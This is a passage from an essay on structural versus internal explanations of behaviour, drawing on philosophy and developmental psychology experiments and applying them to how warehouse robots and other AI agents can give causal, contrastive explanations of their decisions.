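Some philosophers of social science doubt that a structure can affect people except through their minds. On their view, Lisa's beliefs and desires fully explain why she left her job. Haslanger agrees that Lisa's decision was her own and rational. But women with very different histories and personalities make the same decision in the same position, and their individual psychologies don't explain why. The structure explains this pattern, and also why Lisa believed she had so few options.

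Another objection is that structures are only background conditions, like the oxygen in a forest fire. Haslanger's reply uses an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which Clyde stands up when the Queen enters the room. Her entrance triggers his standing and explains why he stood at that moment, but not why he stood rather than clapping or taking off his hat. He stood rather than doing something else because he is her subject and etiquette requires subjects to stand. Whether the etiquette is background therefore depends on the contrast in the question, as it did for the site rule.

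*What is social structural explanation?* (Ross, 2023) raises a more serious problem for Haslanger's own account, which explains the behaviour of a part by the whole it belongs to. Being part of something is not a causal relation. It should be possible to change a cause without changing its effect in the same act, but nobody can move the ball without moving the treat inside it. People also belong to many wholes that don't explain what happens to them. In Ross's example, Jason loses his factory job after the city cancels the only bus that could get him to work by 6 a.m. He belongs to a family, a church and the population of the Earth, but none of these explains why he lost his job.

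Ross keeps Haslanger's idea that structures constrain people but drops the claim about parts and wholes. On this account, a structure is a causal constraint, meaning a cause with four additional features:

- It limits which outcomes are possible.
- People usually think of it as external to the process it limits.
- It is relatively fixed compared with the other causes.
- It guides the outcome rather than triggering it.

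The bus service passes the usual counterfactual test for a cause, since Jason would have kept his job if the bus had kept running. Ross's account doesn't require a physical process connecting cause and effect, so a missing bus can count as a cause.

The account also leaves room for choice. Ross compares structure and choice to the battery and switch of a torch, each of which affects the light only if the other is in the right state. The structure determines a person's options, and the person chooses one. If the bus had been running and Jason had decided not to take it, his choice would explain why he lost his job. A structure explains more of the outcome when it leaves fewer options.

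This is a good answer for rules and resources, which somebody can add or remove, but it may not cover everything that philosophers call structural. *Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* notes that philosophers have also used the word for competition that restricts the possible combinations of individuals, as Garfinkel's curve does, and Ross allows that some structural explanations may not be causal. A designer can leave that question open, because a manager can switch a site rule on or off.

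### "Because she is a girl"

People often explain behaviour by naming a category, as in "she left her job because she is a woman". This explanation has an internal reading, about women's inborn preferences, and a structural one, about the position women occupy. Because most women do occupy that position, what people observe usually fits both readings. Many psychologists had nevertheless treated such explanations as a sign of essentialism, the belief that a category has an underlying nature that causes its members' features.

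In 2018, Vasilyeva and colleagues tested whether people recognise the structural reading. They told 89 children aged three to six and 67 adults about a school where girls and boys have separate classrooms. Each pupil tosses a pebble towards a yellow bucket and a green one, then plays Yellow-Ball or Green-Ball depending on where it lands. The girls mostly play Yellow-Ball and the boys mostly play Green-Ball. In one version of the story, the buckets are the same size, which suggests that the girls are aiming for the yellow one. In the other, the yellow bucket is much larger in the girls' classroom, and the green one in the boys'.

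Participants of all ages gave more structural explanations for why the girls play Yellow-Ball so much when the buckets differed in size. Even then, three- and four-year-olds gave more internal explanations than structural ones, while five- and six-year-olds gave more structural ones. Participants then learned that a girl, Suzy, had moved to the boys' classroom because her parents knew the teacher. Both children and adults thought she was more likely to switch to Green-Ball when the buckets differed in size, and among adults the difference was two standard deviations. Adults were also less willing to define a girl as "a person who plays Yellow-Ball a lot" when the buckets differed in size, by about half a standard deviation, but children were not. Bucket size had no detectable effect on anyone's rating of the explanation "because Suzy is a girl".

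Vasilyeva and Lombrozo followed this with three experiments, in which a total of 281 adults read about Borunians, immigrants in an invented country called Kemi. In the first experiment, 77 people learned 18 facts about Borunians. Some facts came with an internal explanation, such as that Borunians have a special tattoo because their traditions are part of their identity. Others had a structural explanation, such as that Borunians hold poorly paid jobs because the law keeps them out of better ones whenever an equally qualified citizen applies. The remaining facts were incidental, such as that Borunians buy a lot of coal for barbecues. A separate group had estimated that each kind of fact was true of a little over 80% of Borunians, so differences in frequency can't account for the results.

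Participants thought "because he is a Borunian" explained structural facts about as well as internal ones, and both better than incidental ones. But they thought "a person who holds a poorly paid job" was a worse definition of a Borunian than one that cited an internal feature. They were also more willing to say that Borunians would still truly be Borunians without their structural features than without their internal ones.

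In the third experiment, 157 people learned how common each feature was and read an internal explanation, a structural one or none. They then judged whether general statements such as "Borunians hold poorly paid jobs" were true. They accepted 66% of the statements after internal explanations, 65% after structural ones and 61% after none, but these rates were not reliably different. Finally, they rated their confidence that each feature was also true of four individuals.

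| Individual | Borunian by birth? | In the Borunians' position in Kemi? | Effect of the explanation on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azz, a Borunian in Kemi | Yes | Yes | Higher after either explanation than after none |
| Nuvo, who left Kemi long ago | Yes | No | Lower after a structural explanation than after an internal one or none |
| Pau, whom Borunians in Kemi secretly adopted | No | Yes | Higher after a structural explanation than an internal one for uncommon features, but otherwise unclear |
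| Eken, another resident of Kemi | No | No | Lower after either explanation than after none |

The results for Azz show why it is hard to tell from ordinary conversation which reading someone has in mind. Both readings lead people to expect the next Borunian in Kemi to be like the last. They lead to different expectations when someone leaves the position, as Nuvo and Suzy did. The evidence is weaker for a newcomer who takes up the position, perhaps because Pau's secret adoption was so unusual.

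### The bias towards inherent explanations

People tend to explain what a group does by something inherent in its members, a tendency psychologists call the inherence bias. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo found it in their second experiment, which asked 47 people what someone might mean by a general statement about an immigrant group, the Borunians. Without an explanation, participants found an internal meaning ("by virtue of being Borunians") more plausible than a structural one ("by virtue of their position in Kemi society"). They did not reliably find the structural meaning more plausible than "for no particular reason". When given a one-line structural explanation, participants found the structural meaning the most plausible, but they still found the internal meaning more plausible than "for no particular reason".

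Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo, in *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism*, studied how 223 children aged three to eight understand such statements. The children learned that Zarpies sleep in tall trees and Lollies sleep in caves. Some also learned that Zarpies share their land with giants, and Lollies with elves. Compared with children who heard only the general statements, those who also heard about the giants and elves were less likely to expect a baby born to a Zarpie and raised by Lollies to grow up like its birth mother. But they extended a new feature from one Zarpie to others just as readily. We would expect this if living among giants makes all Zarpies alike.

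Children who heard general statements without the giants and elves were no more likely to expect the baby to take after its birth mother than children who heard only about individual Zarpies. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that general statements encourage essentialism. The study is good evidence that structural information weakens essentialist expectations, but it does not show that general statements created them.

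The bias is harder to shift when people already have an explanation in mind. Yang, Naas and Dunham, in *Testing the limits of structural thinking about gender*, repeated the bucket story with 96 children, then told 96 others a version in which girls mostly play with pink dolls and boys with blue trucks. In the first study, seven- and eight-year-olds rated the structural explanation higher and the internal one lower when the buckets differed in size. In the second, children of the same age also rated the structural explanation higher, but their ratings of the internal one did not reliably change. They seem to have accepted the structural explanation without giving up the internal one.

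### What structural explanations change

If people accept that someone's position explains their behaviour, they might also judge and treat that person differently. The evidence is stronger for judgements than for treatment.

Yang and colleagues asked children about pupils who didn't follow their group's pattern. In the story about dolls and trucks, children generally judged these pupils more harshly than pupils who followed the pattern, but not when unequal buckets explained it. In the story about the two ball games, the corresponding difference fell just short of statistical significance. Children approved more of a girl who switched games than of one who didn't, possibly because she was fitting in with her new classroom. In the second study, children also chose a playmate, and they preferred the pupil who followed the pattern regardless of the size of the buckets.

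Vasil, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Structural explanations lead young children and adults to rectify resource inequalities*, found a larger effect on how people share things. They told 201 children aged three to six and 201 adults that pupils at one school had baked five pies and pupils at another only one. Some participants heard that the first group had worked harder, some heard the structural explanation that the first school was rich and bought more ingredients, and the rest heard no explanation. Everyone then divided six new pies between the schools. After the structural explanation, 54% of children gave more pies to the school that had baked one, compared with 30% after no explanation and 27% after the explanation about effort. Adults also favoured that school more after the structural explanation, and much less after the explanation about effort, than they did after no explanation.

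The structural explanation told children that one school was poor, so some of them may simply have wanted to help it. The explanation had a modest effect on whom children preferred as friends. The share who preferred pupils from the school with more pies fell from 36% to 21%, mostly because more children had no preference. The share who preferred the other school's pupils rose only from 10% to 13%.

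The stability of a cause seems to matter, as well as whether it is external. Vasil and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Michael Rizzo and colleagues, in which an inequality arose because one person favoured boys or girls. Only 14% of children in that earlier study fully corrected the inequality, compared with 48% of those who heard the structural explanation about pies. The studies used different stories and age ranges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

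Structural explanations can also affect what people want to change. Zhang, Liu and Markman (2023), in *Let's talk structure*, told 90 adults about an island where Zarpies do dangerous, badly paid work harvesting fruit from the sea while another group has comfortable management jobs. The explanation was the Zarpies' powerful bodies, their traditions, or a government requirement that they complete expensive paperwork before taking other jobs. Adults who read about the paperwork considered the inequality less acceptable. They were also much more likely to suggest opening up jobs or removing barriers, though that solution followed almost directly from the story. Among 70 children aged seven to nine, the effects were weaker. The type of explanation did not reliably affect the children's predictions about the job of a Zarpie raised in another country.

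### The replacement test

This research suggests a way to test whether an agent's post explains something it did. The post is the agent's job, together with the permissions, tools, instructions and incentives that come with it. Designers can ask whether another agent in the same post would have done the same. They can also ask what the original agent would have done in a different post, as Vasilyeva and Lombrozo did with Nuvo.

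Applying the research in this way is an inference, since none of these experiments included questions about a robot or a language model. They do not show whether people distinguish an agent from its role or whether they have an inherence bias about machines.

We can apply the test to the site rule at the two warehouses, only one of which has the rule. Suppose the makers also borrow a robot of another make, whose developers never rewarded it for punctuality. Each robot makes 100 trips at each site while a pallet is in the short aisle.

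| | Site with the rule | Site without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 99 detours, 1 return to the depot | 100 waits |
| Replacement robot | 100 returns to the depot | 100 waits |

Neither robot ever waits where the rule applies, and both always wait where it doesn't, so the rule explains why the original robot didn't wait. It doesn't explain why that robot took the long aisle rather than returning to the depot, since the replacement was under the same rule and went back every time. That difference comes from the robots, which their developers trained differently. A full answer to the supervisor would be that robots may not wait in the aisles here, and that this one has learned to deliver on time.

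The replacement test doesn't distinguish a structural constraint from a passing circumstance, since the pallet would have kept any robot out of the short aisle. The makers also need to ask whether the constraint will still apply on later trips. If a lorry leaves pallets in the aisle every morning, the delivery schedule is a stable constraint even though each pallet is temporary.

It can be difficult to decide what belongs to the post. A deadline set by the site does, because it applies to whichever robot makes the delivery. The rewards from training also came from outside the robot, but they changed its software, and the robot takes those changes with it to any other site. Vasilyeva and colleagues make a similar distinction about people. They cite research by Rangel and Keller on the belief that social forces permanently shape a person's character. Although the causes in this belief are external,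 it is associated with the same stereotypes and prejudice as essentialism, because the causes are thought to have become part of the person.

The same rule against waiting can belong to the post or to the robot, depending on how engineers implement it. If the robot reads the rule from the site's settings, it will wait when it is moved to a site without the rule. If engineers trained it never to wait, it won't wait there either. To tell which is the case, they have to move the original robot. Replacing it at the first site would not reveal the difference, because the rule would stop the replacement from waiting in either case.

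The replacement also has to differ from the original in relevant ways. Two robots with the same navigation software may make the same mistake because of a shared fault, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the situation caused it. Language models trained on similar text may also share faults. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model has access to every client's folder, is told to attach the newest file, and sends a client's confidential file to the wrong person. If several quite different models make the same mistake with the same instructions and access, the company should change the instructions and access before it pays for another model. A careful human employee would also be a useful comparison.

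The wording of an explanation matters if people treat robots as they treat social groups. A supervisor who hears that "these robots don't wait in aisles" may assume that the makers built them that way and that they won't wait in the aisles of another warehouse either. If she hears that "robots may not wait in the aisles here", she can infer that the behaviour comes from a site rule and that she should ask about the rules when she moves to another site. She also knows to ask a manager to change the rule if she wants the robot to wait.

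## Building the explanations an agent gives

A designer who accepts the findings so far still has to turn them into a program. The warehouse robot's supervisor will ask a short, often incomplete question. To answer it, the robot has a log of the trip, its own controller and perhaps a simulator.

### Miller's synthesis

For a long time, researchers in explainable AI relied mostly on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that they should use the social sciences instead, because the experts who build a system are poor judges of what will help a lay user. He surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four main findings from them:

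- People want to know why one thing happened rather than another.
- They expect one or two causes rather than all of them, and their choice is biased in regular ways.
- They find causes more satisfying than statistics, and the most probable explanation is not always the best one for the listener.
- Explaining is a social act, so a speaker's choice of words depends on what she thinks the listener already believes.

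The third finding rests partly on Lombrozo's experiments with sick aliens. Miller also draws on her work for the claims that explaining mainly serves learning and that people reason differently about functions and mechanisms. His account of contrast comes mainly from Peter Lipton, Germund Hesslow and Denis Hilton, and his social account from Hilton and the philosopher Paul Grice. A designer who doubted Lombrozo's results could therefore still accept most of Miller's advice about contrast and conversation.

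Miller goes beyond Lombrozo's evidence in one place, where he reports her as arguing that people prefer functional to mechanistic explanations of why an object exists. The 2010 paper he cites is mainly about how people rate causes, as in the stories about the stereo and the shrimp. In later work that Miller also discusses, she, Vasilyeva and Wilkenfeld found that the preference depends on the listener's task. So his survey is not a good reason to make an agent cite purposes by default.

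Miller also infers from Lombrozo's and Rehder's work that people should need fewer explanations as they get to know a system. If so, an agent that explains every decision unprompted will become a distraction, so agents should usually wait for a question.

### From question to answer

Once the question comes, the robot can answer it in seven steps:

1. Identify the contrast case.
2. Obtain a causal model of the decision.
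3. Change variables in the model and rerun it to find candidate causes.
4. Select among the candidates.
5. Choose the kind of explanation.
6. Put it into words.
7. Allow a follow-up question.

Miller calls the contrast case the foil. It is a different outcome, such as the robot taking the short aisle, whereas a counterfactual, in his usage, is a case with a different cause, such as an empty short aisle. The robot has to find a change in the causes that would have produced the foil.

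If the supervisor asks only "Why did it take the long aisle?", the robot can ask what she expected. When that is impractical, Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil. The robot takes the short aisle on about 9 trips in 10, so it can reasonably guess that she expected the short aisle.

The causal model is usually a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that calculate each variable's value from its causes. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sailors who avoid scurvy by eating fruit. Fruit raises their intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy, so the equation for scurvy contains vitamin C but not fruit. Further variables represent chance and anything else outside the model.

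For the robot, the equation for the route might be these three rules:

- If nothing blocks the short aisle, take it.
- If something blocks it and the site allows waiting, wait.
- If something blocks it and the site forbids waiting, take the long aisle if the navigation works, and return to the depot if it doesn't.

To test a cause, the program changes its value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Deng and colleagues call this an intervention. When the question is about a particular past event, the program must also keep the outside factors as they were, or a different result might be due to luck. The robot therefore has to rerun this trip, with the same load and traffic, rather than an average trip.

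| Change to the trip | What the robot does | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pallet | Takes the short aisle | Why didn't it take the short aisle? |
| Suspend the site rule | Waits | Why didn't it wait? |
| Break the navigation | Returns to the depot | Why didn't it go back to the depot? |
| Start the trip an hour later, with the pallet still there | Takes the long aisle | None |

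The detour depends on the pallet, the rule and the navigation, but only removing the pallet produces the foil, in which the robot takes the short aisle. The program can therefore narrow down which causes to cite by searching for changes that produce the foil. If a forklift also blocks the aisle, no single change will produce the foil, and the program has to try pairs of changes.

Several candidates can remain. The pallet, the scanner's reading of it and the software's decision to rule out the aisle all lie on the same causal path, and changing any of them would send the robot down the short aisle. The robot can rank these candidates with the selection scores described earlier and drop what the supervisor already knows. Her task then determines whether it should cite a purpose, a mechanism or a site rule.

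A template with one slot for the cause and one for what would have happened otherwise is often enough to word an explanation, such as "Something was blocking the short aisle. Otherwise the robot would have gone that way."

If the supervisor then asks why the robot didn't wait, it keeps its record of the trip, makes waiting the new foil and searches again. The same step also corrects a wrong guess about what she meant the first time. If she asks who left the pallet there, the model has no variable for that, so the robot should say it doesn't know.

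### Action influence models

Madumal, Miller and colleagues made an early attempt to build such a system in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). They worked with agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way learns which actions earn reward but not how its environment works, so it cannot work out what a different action would have led to. Madumal and colleagues added a separate causal model for that purpose, called an action influence model.

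Their main example was a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. The designer draws the causal graph by hand and labels each arrow with an action. For instance, the arrow from the number of workers to the number of supply depots applies only when the agent builds a depot. The arrows from depots and barracks to the size of the army apply only when the agent trains soldiers. The graph ends at the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which represent the agent's rewards.

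The graph gives the direction of each influence, and the program learns its size while the agent trains. It stores each experience as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, then fits a regression equation that predicts a variable from those with arrows pointing to it. Each experience updates only the equations for the action the agent took. When the agent builds a depot, for example, the program adjusts the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

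A complete explanation of an action follows the arrows from the action to every reward it can lead to. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards. The StarCraft chain from depots to army to destroyed enemies has only these parts, so the minimally complete explanation omits nothing. For the robot, a longer chain might run from its position in the long aisle to the distance left, then to the arrival time, and then to a punctual delivery. The minimally complete explanation would leave out the distance.

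To explain why the agent did not take some other action, the program uses the equations to simulate conditions in which that action would have been the best choice. It then compares the two chains and reports only the differences. Suppose a player asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The agent has one depot, but in the simulated state, where barracks would have been the best choice, it has three. The program's explanation is that the agent built the depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

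Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 Americans recruited online, divided evenly among four groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing, and those in the explanation groups could ask why it did or did not take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

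| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, abstract | 10.90 |
| Causal, with finer actions | 10.20 |
| Variables the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the abstract causal explanations scored higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). People given the version with finer actions did not score reliably higher than either of those two groups. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned a score of 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. Even the best group scored well below full marks.

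Participants rated the abstract causal explanations about 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the lists of variables on 5-point scales for satisfaction, completeness and sufficient detail, but they did not reliably report understanding the agent better. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups on any of four measures. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case better explanations should not have raised people's trust.

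The method is weak at identifying purposes because it cites every reward that an action can lead to, whether or not that reward affected what the agent learned. If the robot's makers had also given it a tiny reward for passing a charging point in the long aisle, the explanation would include charging, even if the robot would have learned the same detour without that reward. The makers would need the check on training described earlier to remove charging from the explanation.

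### Modelling the agent's own calculation

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), Nashed, Goldman and colleagues criticised action influence models for requiring a predefined graph and a fixed list of actions. They built their own causal model from the calculation that determines what the agent does.

Their method applies to a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of choices with uncertain results. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and the rewards. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the best policy picks the action with the highest value:

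value of an action = sum over next states of probability × (reward + γ × value of the next state)

The number γ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. If we ignore γ, the value of the long aisle is 0.8 points, its average reward from the earlier training example.

Each part of this calculation can serve as a cause, which gives four types of explanation:

| Type of cause | Example for the robot |
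|---|---|
| Feature of the current state | A pallet is in the short aisle |
| Reward | A punctual delivery earns 1 point |
| Transition probability | The long aisle gets the robot there on time 8 times in 10 |
| Value of a later state | Once in the long aisle, the robot can expect 0.8 points |

Nashed and colleagues use one causal model for features of the state and another for the rest, including rewards and probabilities. The first model keeps the robot's policy fixed and shows what the robot would do in other circumstances. In the second, changing a reward or a probability means recomputing the policy, so the result shows what the robot would do if its makers had set it a different problem. A supervisor usually needs explanations from the first model, while a developer who suspects that the rewards are wrong needs the second.

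The MeanRESP algorithm scores each feature of the state by how much it affects the agent's action. It changes a feature to each of its other possible values and records how often the action changes. If changing that feature alone never alters the action, the algorithm changes other features along with it and lowers the original feature's score for each one it has to add. This lets it find causes that the simple counterfactual test misses, such as a pallet when a forklift is also in the way.

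If we apply MeanRESP to the ordinary detour and give the pallet, the navigation and the rule two possible values each, all three score 0.5, because for each of them one of the two values would change the action. The score does not depend on how often each condition occurs or which foil the supervisor has in mind, so the robot would still need the steps that deal with contrast and selection.

Nashed and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach one of several goals and may break down on the way. In one case, the robot turned left, and MeanRESP gave the highest score, 0.85, to the fact that it was two steps from failure. Heading straight for the nearby goal would have led to a breakdown. In another pair of cases, the robot turned left both times. When the reward for a repair was −1, the rewards at two of the goals were causes of the turn. When the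 researchers changed the repair reward to 2, one of those goal rewards stopped being a cause, because the robot now planned to collect repairs repeatedly and never reach that goal. An engineer could use such explanations to discover a badly chosen reward even when the robot's next move is the same.

They also asked 189 people in the United States and Canada to watch three clips of a simulated car on a motorway and rank seven explanations of what it did. Four explanations came from the causal method and three from older rules of thumb, and all used the same sentence template. For each type of cause that both approaches covered, people preferred the causal version. But people also preferred one older method's explanations, which cited features of the road, over causal explanations that cited rewards or probabilities, so what an explanation cited mattered as well as the method that produced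 it.

The study measured only preference, and the causal explanations may have had an advantage because they contained more information. In Nashed and colleagues' example, the older method's explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in that lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. The causal method can also be slow. In the worst case, the running time of MeanRESP at least quadruples with each added feature, although the researchers say it usually runs much faster.

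### Getting the causal model from data or from the controller

The 2020 and 2022 systems depended on a graph or decision problem that someone had already written. Newer systems obtain more of the model automatically.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn the graph from recordings of the agent at work. For each pair of variables, their program makes multiple estimates of how much a change in one would alter the other while the rest stay the same. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of these estimates have the same sign. The method identifies causes only if the variables include everything that influences both members of a pair, which Zhang and colleagues assume. The program builds one graph for the agent's behaviour in general and another for each situation.

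They also stopped attaching arrows to actions, because in a game where each side commands many units, an arrow from attackers to the enemy's base adds nothing to what a spectator can see. Their graphs show strategy instead, such as how barracks lead to more archers, and archers to fewer heavy enemy units. In a small version of such a game, the model predicted the agent's actions with 86% accuracy, compared with 80% for a decision tree. The decision tree did better in the much simpler task of balancing a pole.

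Eight experienced strategy game players then predicted what would happen next in the game. They got all 8 questions right with the causal graph and 4 of 8 without it. Without the graph, they saw a score for each feature's contribution and could look back at earlier moments, so the two conditions differed in more than the graph. The numbers are also too small for firm conclusions. The system still relies on experts to choose the variables.

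*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, includes an experiment in which a program learned a causal model alongside the agent's policy. The program's explanations varied 82% less across similar states than random explanations did, but random explanations are a weak baseline.

If engineers wrote the robot's controller, a program can extract most of the causal model from it. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) does this for behaviour trees, which are diagrams of conditions and actions that a robot works through repeatedly in a fixed order. The user supplies a fact and a foil, and the program searches for changes that would have produced the foil.

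In one example, a robot leads a memory exercise and ends it after a wrong answer. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't repeat the sequence. The explanation is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. The program stores past states, so the caregiver can then ask why the frustration level was so high.

Love and colleagues tested the search on randomly generated trees by altering one variable at the start and asking why the robot's behaviour had changed. In all 687 cases where it changed, the list of explanations included the altered variable, and no search took more than 0.4 seconds. The search found 3.7 explanations per question on average, so a robot would still have to select among them. The search can also miss causes if engineers describe a node's inputs and outputs wrongly.

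### Simulators and language models

A trained neural network has no such diagram, but developers can often run it in a simulator. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model runs tests in a simulator before it writes an explanation.

The language model receives a description of a traffic scene and a question, such as why a car moved to the left lane. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently or look up what one was doing. The simulator reruns the scene, with the other drivers responding to the change, and returns the result as text. The model drafts an explanation and may run another test, for up to 10 rounds. In the lane-change example, the first car stayed in its lane when the model removed a car that was merging from the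 side, so the explanation named the merging car.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on 10 driving scenes, with and without a simulator. Another language model graded the explanations against an expert's on a 5-point scale. Average correctness was 0.23 to 0.64 points higher with the simulator for all five models. Explanations from four of the models helped the grader predict where the car was heading, but only two models' explanations helped it predict the car's next action.

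The comparison favors AXIS because, for each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the best-scoring explanation from any round, whereas a model without the simulator had only one attempt. No people judged the explanations, and the grader marked some down for lacking exact times and distances that a person might not want. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

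Even so, the division of labour is good, because a language model alone can write a plausible cause that had nothing to do with the decision. In AXIS, the evidence about causes comes from reruns of the actual driving policy. The language model could still choose uninformative tests or misreport their results, so the robot's makers should store the reruns with the explanation. Love and colleagues are more sceptical, citing a user study in which people found explanations written by a language model less understandable and less trustworthy than ones from a template.

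*TalkToAgent* (2025) instead uses language models to match an engineer's question to a suitable explanation tool and put the tool's output into words. Its test case was a controller for four connected water tanks. The engineer still has to specify the alternative to explore, so she can find out what a different valve setting would have done, but not which setting would have given the result she wanted.

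Rerunning is harder when the agent is a language model, because the same request can produce different actions. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, consider a user who tells such an agent how to manage a wireless network and later wonders whether other wording would have worked better. If she tries the new wording, she can't tell its effect from chance. Their method uses the original outcome to infer the hidden factors that probably influenced it, then generates a set of possible outcomes for the new wording that contains the true counterfactual outcome with high probability. The method did considerably better than simple rerunning.

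*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) raises another problem. Earlier methods worked on tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. This is too fine-grained for an agent that acts by writing free text, because many different strings can amount to the same action. If the office assistant from the earlier example sends the wrong file, the company wants to know whether it would have sent that file under different instructions, regardless of how it phrased the email.

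### Auditors and experts

Most of these systems follow Miller in taking everyday explanation as their model, the only kind his survey covers. It may be a bad model for anyone whose job is to find faults. People like simple explanations even when they are less likely to be true. Miller writes that if the aim is to win a listener's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation could sometimes be better. Short explanations also leave out most of the causes, and an auditor may be looking for one the agent left out.

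Miller's survey contains a partial reply, which is that everyday explanations already vary with the listener. He quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson, who says that a physician would explain a death in a road accident by bleeding, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a faulty brake and a town planner by tall shrubs at the turning. All four explanations can be true. Designers can likewise have a robot fit its explanation to the question without adopting people's preference for short answers. The robot can keep its full causal model and all its reruns, and give each person the part she needs.

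The reply answers the complaint about brevity but does not justify giving convincing explanations that are probably false. An agent should discard false explanations before it considers what a listener would like to hear. Miller assumes that an agent explaining its own decision is certain of the causes. That is reasonable for a hand-written controller, but the makers of a trained network cannot be certain of the causes, and whether its stated reasons are the real ones has to be tested separately.

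There is some evidence that people who need to understand a system do better with more information. Miller describes a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although such explanations took more effort to use. But experts can't always make sense of a raw causal model. One player who tried CausalXRL was confused by two units that each seemed to reduce the number of the other, until an experimenter helped the player see a trade-off in what the agent could build. An auditor should have access to the whole model, along with an explanation of how to read it.

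### Three answers about one detour

Suppose the robot scrapes a shelf as it turns into the long aisle, and a floor worker, an engineer and an accident investigator all ask about the trip.

The worker sees the robot coming and wants to know why it is in her aisle. The normal case is the short aisle, so the robot uses that as the foil. Its display reads:

> Something is blocking the short aisle, so this robot is using the long one to deliver on time. It will use the short aisle again once it's clear. If both aisles are blocked, it will go back to the depot.

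She needs to predict the robot's movements and may be able to move the pallet. The answer therefore names the one cause she can change, gives the purpose and states its limits. It leaves out the site rule, because she didn't ask why the robot wasn't waiting, and the scanner, because she can't act on a measurement.

The engineer wants to know whether the robot was right to reject the short aisle. Her foil is also the short aisle, but her task is to look for a fault:

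> At 10.42 the scanner reported an obstacle 1.2 metres wide in the short aisle, which is 2 metres wide. That left a gap of 0.8 metres, but the route planner requires at least 0.9. The planner chose the short aisle in a rerun without the obstacle and in another with an obstacle 1 metre wide. The navigation system reported no errors.

The explanation is mechanistic because she has to compare each stage with what should have happened. She can measure the pallet to check the scanner and decide whether 0.9 metres is a sensible limit. Knowing the purpose would not help her do either. If she finds that the pallet is only 1 metre wide, she can then ask about the scanner's calibration.

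The investigator's question is about the scrape, so the robot has a different event to explain. The foil is the same turn without any contact with the shelf:

> The robot hit the shelf while turning at 0.8 metres per second. It cleared the shelf in a simulation of the same turn at 0.4 metres per second. It made the turn because a pallet blocked the short aisle and a site rule forbids waiting. It did not make the turn in simulations that removed either the pallet or the rule. The developers rewarded punctual deliveries and penalised collisions. They have not retrained the robot without the reward for punctuality, so nobody knows whether that reward led it to turn so fast. There is no record of anyone testing this turn, or of who left the pallet in the aisle.

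This answer is the longest because several people's choices may have contributed, and the investigator has to decide which of those choices matter. It includes the rule because a manager chose it and could change it. The worker and the engineer didn't need that information. The answer doesn't describe the robot as trying to deliver on time, since that wording could make the robot seem like the one to blame. It also separates what the simulations established from what nobody has tested, so the investigator knows to ask the developers for a retraining run and the site manager for the morning's delivery records.

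## Training agents on explanations

A reward shows the warehouse robot that a trip went well but not why, so it needs many trips to find out what mattered. A trainer could save it some of these trips by explaining that the long aisle was right because something was blocking the short one. People learn from explanations in roughly this way, and there is now good evidence that artificial agents can too, though both can also learn the wrong thing from them.

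### What people learn from explanations

In Bob Rehder's experiments with the invented Kehoe ants, telling people what caused an ant's property almost removed the effect of similarity on how readily they extended that property to another ant. In one experiment, 24 students rated from 0 to 100 how likely a second ant was to share the property. Without an explanation, they rated an ant that matched the first on three of four features 34 points higher than an ant that matched on only one. With an explanation, the difference was 6 points.

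People are usually more willing to conclude that a whole category has a property when two very different members have it than when two similar ones do. Lombrozo reports that this preference disappeared when Rehder explained the property to participants. But in an experiment with 30 students, half ignored the stated cause and relied on how typical the ant was, while the other half did the reverse.

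People also learn from explanations they produce themselves, even without feedback. This self-explanation effect is largest on problems that go beyond the ones people have studied. In one study that Lombrozo reviews, schoolchildren practised sums such as 7 + 3 + 4 = 7 + __. Those who also explained the solutions to themselves were more likely to solve later problems that involved subtraction.

Explanations can help learners even when they are wrong. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes a study in which eighth-graders read a text about blood circulation. Those who explained it to themselves did better on a later test than those who read it twice, although many of their explanations were wrong. One possible reason is that putting a mistaken assumption into words makes it easier to notice.

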